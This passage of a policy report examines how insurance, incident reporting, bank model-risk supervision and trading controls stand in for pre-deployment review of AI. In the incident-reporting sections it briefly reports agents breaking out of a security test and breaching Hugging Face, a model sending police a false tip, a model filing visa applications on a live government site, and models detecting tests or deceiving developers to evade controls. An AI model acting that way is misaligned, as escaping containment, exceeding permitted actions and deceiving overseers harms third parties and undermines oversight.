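| Munich Re | Cover for the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself |
| Beazley | Structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover |

Munich Re's policy comes closest to replacing a review, because the insurer examined the tool and will lose money if its judgement was wrong. But specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is ample for many chatbot errors but far too little for the disaster in the worked example.

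The leading developers can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and CSIS reports that it is paying from its own balance sheet. Developers also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Under those terms, a hospital that paid $200,000 a year for a model could recover no more than that from OpenAI if the model's error led to a $10 million lawsuit.

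CSIS argues that many businesses treat activities they can't insure as if they were illegal, and worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. Exclusions would then work like a review that rejects every company. But they can only deter companies that know about them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned insurance brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover, and Kenneally told Hinton much the same.

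A company that discovers its policy excludes AI losses has to bear them itself, which at least removes the moral hazard. A large company may become more careful as a result, but a small one still can't pay, and the people it harms go uncompensated. Neither company learns from the exclusion what it should fix.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers can't set sensible conditions and discounts unless they know what causes losses, and they know little about what causes losses from AI. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and noted that most answers relied on opinion, because insurers collected little information about how customers used AI.

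The losses so far also vary too much to give a useful average. CSIS lists losses from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It also reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for whether the insurer can find out what the customer knows.

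More data will help insurers estimate the risk of common errors, but it won't help much with catastrophes. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe, which gives an insurer 50 company-years of experience. By the 3/n rule used for monitoring, the chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 6% per company per year. The expected payout on a $2 billion policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $120 million a year.

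Much of that record would also be out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. They recommend basing prices partly on tests of the current system, which would let an insurer adjust them before claims arrive. Those prices would depend on the tests being reliable, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

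Correlated failure is a separate problem, because it remains even if the insurer knows the odds exactly. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totalling $100 million, and will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion at once. An insurer that had collected $100 million a year for ten years would have a tenth of the money it needed.

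Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. A failure at one of these providers could therefore cause losses at many companies at once. For now, the researchers advise insurers to exclude losses that start with such a failure. That would make the remaining risks easier to insure, but it would leave businesses without cover for the failures they can do least to prevent.

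Trout found that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well once they recognise a risk, even if they are unsure of the odds. They do badly with risks that nobody considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. After the 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the US government agreed to share the largest losses.

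CSIS recommends preparing a similar public backstop for AI, modelled on the 1957 law that made nuclear power insurable. A backstop would let insurers sell more cover, but if taxpayers absorb the largest losses for free, insurers and developers have less reason to prevent them. The government could limit this problem by charging a premium that rises with the risk, but its officials would then have to estimate the same odds that insurers can't estimate.

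## Does reporting incidents prevent the next one?

Insurers struggle to price AI risks partly because few people record what goes wrong. Post-deployment reporting would create those records, and it could also warn other users before they encounter the same failure. But a report can prevent another incident only if someone works out the cause and tells people who can act on it.

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

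### Designing a reporting system

United's warning didn't protect TWA because it wasn't shared outside United. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and lists who submits and receives reports among seven features that designers have to settle. A regulator can order a repair, but people may tell it less if it can also punish them. A neutral body receives more information but can't order anything.

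Designers also have to decide what triggers a report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news stories, accepts near misses as well as harm. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. A broad trigger gives earlier warning but may produce more reports than anyone can read, while a narrow one produces few enough for officials to investigate properly.

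A short deadline makes incidents known quickly, but a company that reports within a day rarely knows the cause. Under some systems, companies therefore send a brief notice first and a fuller account later.

Reporting an incident candidly carries a legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a useful report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. Reporting systems can reduce this risk by hiding the reporter's identity or waiving some penalties.

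*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that to find the cause of an incident, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack this material. Even a developer that has all of it may be unsure of the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem.

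### How incidents drop out before anyone counts them

An incident has to pass through five stages before an authority can learn from it. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 failures.

| Stage | What has to happen | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the failure | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | Somebody realises that the AI contributed | 70% | 420 |
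| Recording | Staff write it down and keep the evidence | 80% | 336 |
| Disclosure | The company tells an outsider | 70% | 235 |
| Capture | The authority files it where analysts can find it | 80% | 188 |

No stage loses more than 40% of the failures that reach it, but fewer than one in five reach the authority. A law requiring companies to disclose every failure they had recorded would raise the number reaching it only to 269, because most of the losses happen before the disclosure stage.

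Automatic monitoring doesn't detect everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Responsibility can also be unclear when a hospital buys software from one firm that runs on another firm's model, since each may expect the others to report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

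The stages also make trends hard to interpret. Suppose that the next year there are only 800 failures, but better monitoring detects 80% of them. The authority would receive 201 reports instead of 188, so reports would rise by 7% even though failures fell by 20%.

### Reporting rules for AI

California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 2027. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules and US federal guidance.

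| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
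| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary, to NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Control incidents and near misses | None in law |

The duties for high-risk systems will probably have little effect until the EU's postponed requirements apply in late 2027.

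California's definition covers four kinds of event. Three require actual harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. New York has adopted the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would probably have made no difference. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what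 they learn.

Deadlines that run from discovery also don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have shortened the delay by at most a couple of weeks, because most of it passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

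Neither state's rule covers most users of AI. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model can't see what people do with their copies, so it may have nothing to report.

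### The federal task force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force began work on a national reporting system in October 2026. Its first action followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force told AI companies to report and immediately remedy such behaviour.

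The instruction has little legal force. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is in charge of building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. That meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan's list of the commitments that six AI companies accepted in December includes none on incident reporting.

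The most detailed federal document so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, though nobody was hurt. The guidance also covers near misses, which Hoefer describes as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

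In November the task force moved from threats to incentives, advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary by the software company Emergent. These limits would not necessarily protect a company from lawsuits by people it harmed, so its lawyers might still advise it to put as little as possible in writing.

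### What the available counts show

No authority appears to have published how many reports it has received under these AI laws. California must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, which may provide the first official figure.

Public databases offer a rough substitute. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such counts combine three quantities:

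**reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported**

If use had grown by 80% over the same period and the share of incidents reported had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 14%. If use had grown by 20%, harm per use would have risen by about 30%.

A single disclosure can dominate the case count in an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the 2025 entries described individual cases or safety tests, so the jump probably comes mainly from a few entries that summarised many cases, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users. The company's decision to publish a number could therefore be mistaken for a sharp rise in harm.

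### Late and missing reports about medical devices

US law has for decades required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices, normally within 30 days of learning of an event. Everhart and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) examined about 4.4 million of these reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022.

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
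|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Impossible to tell, because dates were missing or invalid | 15.5% |

These figures cover only events that somebody reported. Power morcellators, which cut up tissue during surgery, were on the US market from 1991. They could spread an undetected cancer through a patient's abdomen, but the Government Accountability Office found that the FDA received no reports of this until December 2013. A surgeon could easily blame the cancer rather than the device. Once the danger became widely known, almost 300 reports arrived in under three years. AI errors will often go unreported for the same reason, since a doctor who follows bad advice may think the case was just difficult.

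Reports can also reach a regulator without reaching users. The FDA used to let some manufacturers file summaries that stayed out of its public database. Kaiser Health News found that in 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public record would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the practice and released the old reports in 2019, and it put staplers for internal use under stricter rules in 2021.

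The stapler case shows that reports can change regulation, but we can't tell whether fewer patients were hurt afterwards, because the FDA doesn't know how often surgeons used each device and warns against calculating injury rates from its reports. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospitals' own incident reporting systems and found that the systems could improve procedures, but there was little evidence that patients ended up safer.

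### Confidential reporting in aviation

The crash near Dulles led the FAA to set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

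NASA has received more than two million reports since then, and now receives about 100,000 a year. Its analysts warn airlines and the FAA about urgent hazards and publish a monthly newsletter for pilots. The programme is good evidence that protection encourages people to report, though without a comparison group nobody can say how many reports they would have sent anyway.

Evidence that voluntary incident reporting reduced aviation accidents is much weaker. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also acquired better engines, collision-warning systems and training. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. If a thousand pilots report confusion about one runway, the airport has good reason to look at its signs. But if it replaces them and reports fall to 500 the next year, that doesn't prove the new signs worked.

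AI companies could copy parts of aviation's incident reporting system fairly easily. For example, an engineer who told a neutral body that a model had bypassed its controls could be protected from dismissal. Confidentiality would be harder to keep. A pilot who files a report is hard to identify among many thousands, but a description of an unusual incident at a frontier developer might identify the company and even the team.

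### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. The agency extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025.

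By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. These counts don't show that Teslas were the most dangerous cars, because many were on the road and they could send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals relied on customer complaints. NHTSA had no figures for the miles each system had driven and warned against comparing companies.

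Even Tesla was unaware of many crashes involving its cars. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that the company received data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, which happens in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

A company can also leave the most important fact out of its incident report. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Officials could establish what happened because the taxi had recorded video, but few AI systems keep such a clear record.

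The reports have helped regulators act, but their effect on injuries is uncertain. Crash data contributed to an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, and in December 2023 the company recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software were still crashing.

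The data become much more useful when a company also publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its reported crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries per mile. The comparison doesn't show how much reporting contributed to the cars' safety. If a bank or hospital published the number of decisions it made with AI alongside its errors, outsiders could make the same kind of calculation.

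### Can publicity make companies safer?

Better evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from American mines. Since 2010, companies listed on US stock markets have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law mainly made investors more likely to see them. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with other companies' mines and found that the law reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. Inspectors issue the citations, so underreporting by companies can't explain the fall in citations.

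The mines already had inspectors and a common way of counting injuries, which AI lacks. Still, the result suggests that confidential reports, though they may teach engineers more, give investors and customers no reason to press a company to improve. A government could keep detailed accounts of near misses confidential but publish each company's record of serious harm. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, similarly favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

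### Warnings before an irreversible disaster

A report of an irreversible disaster comes too late for its victims. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, a 72-hour reporting deadline might help doctors respond but couldn't undo the release. Supporters of reporting reply that disasters usually follow near misses, which can give warning in time to prevent the disaster.

An authority gets more warning of a disaster if it hears about more of the near misses. Suppose each dangerous breach has an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster, and the authority will act once it has received five reports of near misses. If it hears about every near miss, the chance of a disaster before it acts is about 5%. If it hears about only 18.8% of them, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 23%.

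Some warnings could come before release. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and checks that developers make the necessary repairs. Under such rules, officials might learn about a dangerous tendency while the developer could still hold the model back. Schwab and colleagues cite research that found that neither California's law nor the EU AI Act requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to combine related minor incidents.

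Near misses give no warning of a disaster that happens in a new way. An attacker who behaves normally until the chosen moment leaves no near misses to report, and a system could cause irreversible harm the first time it fails. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm would be widespread and hard to reverse. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

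Warnings also fail when nobody acts on them. After an airliner and a helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, investigators examined earlier flights there. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to the data but left the helicopter route open. If the FAA had agreed beforehand to suspend the route after a certain number of close calls, somebody would have had to justify keeping it open.

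## What stands in for review in finance?

Banks mostly review their own models. Large US banks need regulators' approval for certain models they use to calculate their capital requirements, but a bank can normally start using a credit or fraud model without outside approval. The bank's internal check amounts to pre-deployment review only if its validators can stop a model that a profitable department wants to use.

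The other mechanisms can make up for a weak internal review better in some uses of AI than in others. A lender may not learn for years that a loan was a mistake, while a trading firm can lose millions of dollars in a minute.

### How banks check their own models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of models. Its main idea was "effective challenge", meaning that objective, well-informed people should criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed.

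Validation had three parts. For a model that approves car loans, validators would ask whether its design and data made sense (for instance, whether the data came from a period with unusually few defaults), check that it kept working as the market changed, and compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid. If they found serious deficiencies, the guidance called on the bank to forbid or tightly restrict the model's use until these were fixed. This gave validators something close to a veto, even though they worked for the bank that wanted the model.

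On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
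| Validation before first use | Expected, with rigour matched to the risk | Usual, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A bank that uses a model before validating it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring stands in for review when the bank knows least about the model. Using a model before validation is reasonable if fraudsters have found a way past the old fraud detector, but managers can also call many commercial opportunities urgent.

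The new guidance sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. A 2021 rule had already barred examiners from criticising a bank simply for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

The guidance's exclusion of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions itself, matters more. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, arguing that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that fast-changing technology might need a different approach. Until there is one, banks have to rely on their general risk management. Oddly, the guidance covers a conventional credit score but not an AI agent that can move customers'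 money. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

### What supervisors still examine

When the three agencies replaced the guidance, they also planned a formal request for information on how banks use AI. Such a request imposes no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) noted, but it helps agencies decide whether to act. By early December, the request had not appeared in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) or *2026 News Releases* (2026), which also list joint announcements.

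The OCC published a framework for its examiners on 4 November, aimed mainly at the systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what would happen if it failed, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Before deployment, a bank might record what the system may do, which data it can reach and when someone should suspend it. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no requirements or even expectations for banks. Examiners can ask for these records, but a bank doesn't break a rule by not having them.

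Examiners also have less room to object than they did. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC limited when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to address. The OCC (2026) wants examiners to put material financial risks and serious violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This could save banks pointless paperwork, but validation is also a process, and it is useful because it can find a fault before it causes losses. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop the limits because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

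Supervisors have nevertheless kept asking banks about AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own published list of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

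Banks have a reason to validate a model that could lose them money, whatever the supervisor does. They have less reason to when the losses fall on someone else, such as an applicant the model wrongly rejects.

### Credit decisions

A lender can watch for drift in its applicants from the first day, but it learns slowly whether its decisions were right. If it makes three-year loans and updates its model every six months, it releases six more versions before the first borrowers finish paying. Missed payments give an earlier warning about loans it shouldn't have made, but waiting won't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

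This gap can hide discrimination. The table shows an invented lender with two groups of applicants who are equally likely to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay if approved | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Approved | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 6,650 (95%) | 4,750 (95%) |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 1,350 | 3,250 |

The lender can see that it approves fewer people in group B. But approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, so the lender cannot tell from its records whether the lower approval rate reflects real risk. In fact, the model rejects 41% of the reliable borrowers in group B and 17% of those in group A.

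The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the people its model rejects. With 100 such loans in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But about 90 of the 200 borrowers would default, which at $4,000 a loan would cost $360,000 before counting interest from the others. US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes any comparison less accurate.

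An auditor can instead look for another model that predicts repayment about as well and rejects fewer people from the disadvantaged group. The most detailed public attempt to do this involved Upstart, whose AI model assesses borrowers for banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted applications to Upstart that differed only in the university attended. A graduate of Howard, a historically black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

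Relman Colfax, the monitor, published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. Upstart gave it confidential information about the model and lending data. The advocacy group had lacked this information and could only submit applications and compare the offers. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin large enough to matter, but did not find that the model's inputs acted as close proxies for race. It also looked for less discriminatory alternatives.

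Upstart and the monitor then reached an impasse over how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Any measurement of a model's accuracy has a margin of uncertainty, and the monitor thought an alternative could be viable if its loss of accuracy fell within this margin. Upstart did not accept that test. Both positions are understandable. Suppose an alternative raises the default rate from 5.0% to 5.1%. The difference may be too small to distinguish from chance, but if it is real, a lender with $1 billion in loans would have another $1 million in default.

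The monitor had no veto, so when the two sides disagreed, the decision stayed with Upstart. The monitorship still achieved more than a pass-or-fail certificate would have, because it showed exactly where they differed and gave regulators a specific question to settle. However, Upstart had volunteered, and lenders with worse models have less reason to do so.

Federal supervisors have become less likely to settle that question. In July 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy disadvantages a protected group without singling it out. States can still act, and that month Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose AI underwriting model had allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

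### Trading limits and kill switches

Trading losses build up too fast for a committee to respond, so firms depend on automatic checks. A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the exchange if it is too large, is too far from the market price, or would take the firm past a set amount of risk. A kill switch cancels all of a system's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to use pre-trade limits. European rules require kill switches as well, and require firms to test trading algorithms before using them.

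When Knight Capital's trading system collapsed on 1 August 2012, the firm had these checks, but they weren't connected to its orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of the eight servers on which Knight was installing new software. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software's instructions reactivated it. The old code sent out orders continuously because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

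While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10.2 million a minute. The table shows how much Knight would have lost at that average rate if the trading had been stopped earlier.

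| Trading stopped after | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures are rough, because the positions did not grow at a constant rate and part of the loss came from selling them afterwards. Still, they show why a person watching a screen is a poor safeguard. Knight's staff noticed the positions building up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarm and they didn't know the cause. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

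The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to the system that sent the orders. At the average pace of accumulation, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion of a $2 million position, the error would have cost it about $140,000.

Knight had an even easier chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error in the system. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. It also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Such a check, a small pre-deployment review, might have taken minutes. An elaborate review of the new software alone could easily have missed the problem, because the fault was in the code that remained on the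 eighth server.

Pre-trade limits suit AI particularly well because they work without any understanding of the model. An order for ten million shares is too large whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network produced it. The limits are much less useful against a system that manipulates prices through many small orders, each of which looks normal. A kill switch cancels orders but leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. Knight needed a rescue by outside investors within days, even though the faulty trading had stopped before noon.

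### Live testing in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms use nearly ready AI systems on real customers before full release, while discussing the tests and safeguards with the regulator. It set out this scheme, called AI Live Testing, in September 2025. The FCA named the first participants that December, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and brought in Advai, an AI testing company, to provide technical help.

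The scheme could reveal problems that a bank's validators miss, such as customers misunderstanding a chatbot's answer about their pension. It also lets the FCA see a system before most customers do. Participation is voluntary, so the FCA is not acting as a gatekeeper for AI. But its advice carries more weight than a consultant's would, because it authorises the firms and can restrict their business if a test exposes something dangerous.

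The FCA published its September 2025 statement before the first tests, so it explains the design of live testing but contains no results. A useful evaluation would report how many faults live testing found that the firm's own validation had missed, and how many customers those faults affected before they were found. Even then, the results might not apply to other firms, because a bank that invites the regulator to watch is probably more careful than average.

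Live testing also examines one firm at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting correlated failure.

### When many firms rent the same model

Firms that use the same model can make the same mistakes. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of reliable borrowers will be rejected by all three. If they all use the same model in the same way, they will reject the same 20%, and applying to another of the three won't help. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since even those with different models often buy data from the same credit bureaus.

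Trades that are safe individually can cause a crash when many firms make similar ones at once. If 30 funds each have a $50 million limit and their models all trigger a $40 million sale of the same bond, no fund exceeds its limit, but $1.2 billion of sales reaches the market at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and that AI traders could take similar positions and make a shock worse.

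Banks' own validators are badly placed to notice this. Under the 2026 US guidance, they should consider risks from shared data, assumptions and methods, but they can see these only across their own bank's models. Suppliers may also withhold the code, data or methods behind a rented model. Under the guidance, banks should still validate such a model, largely by studying how it performs. Bowman called the existing US guidance on outside suppliers vague, and regulators proposed a replacement in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

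Supervisors can compare many banks, but they often lack the data to do so. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked consistent definitions and comparable data. Its case study of generative AI pointed to heavy reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models. These analyses identify a plausible danger, but they do not measure how likely a shared model is to cause a crisis.

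The European Union has gone furthest in supervising technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 its financial authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Officials can inspect these companies and, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a service. But suspending a service that hundreds of banks need could cause the disruption this power is meant to prevent.

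A shared model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to banking, as Anthropic's did in June 2026 after the US export-control directive. A bank can protect itself by keeping a second company's model ready and practising the switch. It would also need to check whether both models run on the same cloud. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all those that firms named for their AI systems.

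## What stands in for review in biotechnology?

Biotechnology raises two separate problems. First, companies use AI to make medical products and to support applications for their approval. The FDA can already refuse approval, but it has difficulty applying that power to software that keeps changing. Second, AI models could help someone cause biological harm on purpose. Developers do not need approval from any US authority on those grounds before releasing a model, and the test created by Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. Much of the checking therefore happens elsewhere, such as at companies that make DNA to order.

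### Approving updates in advance

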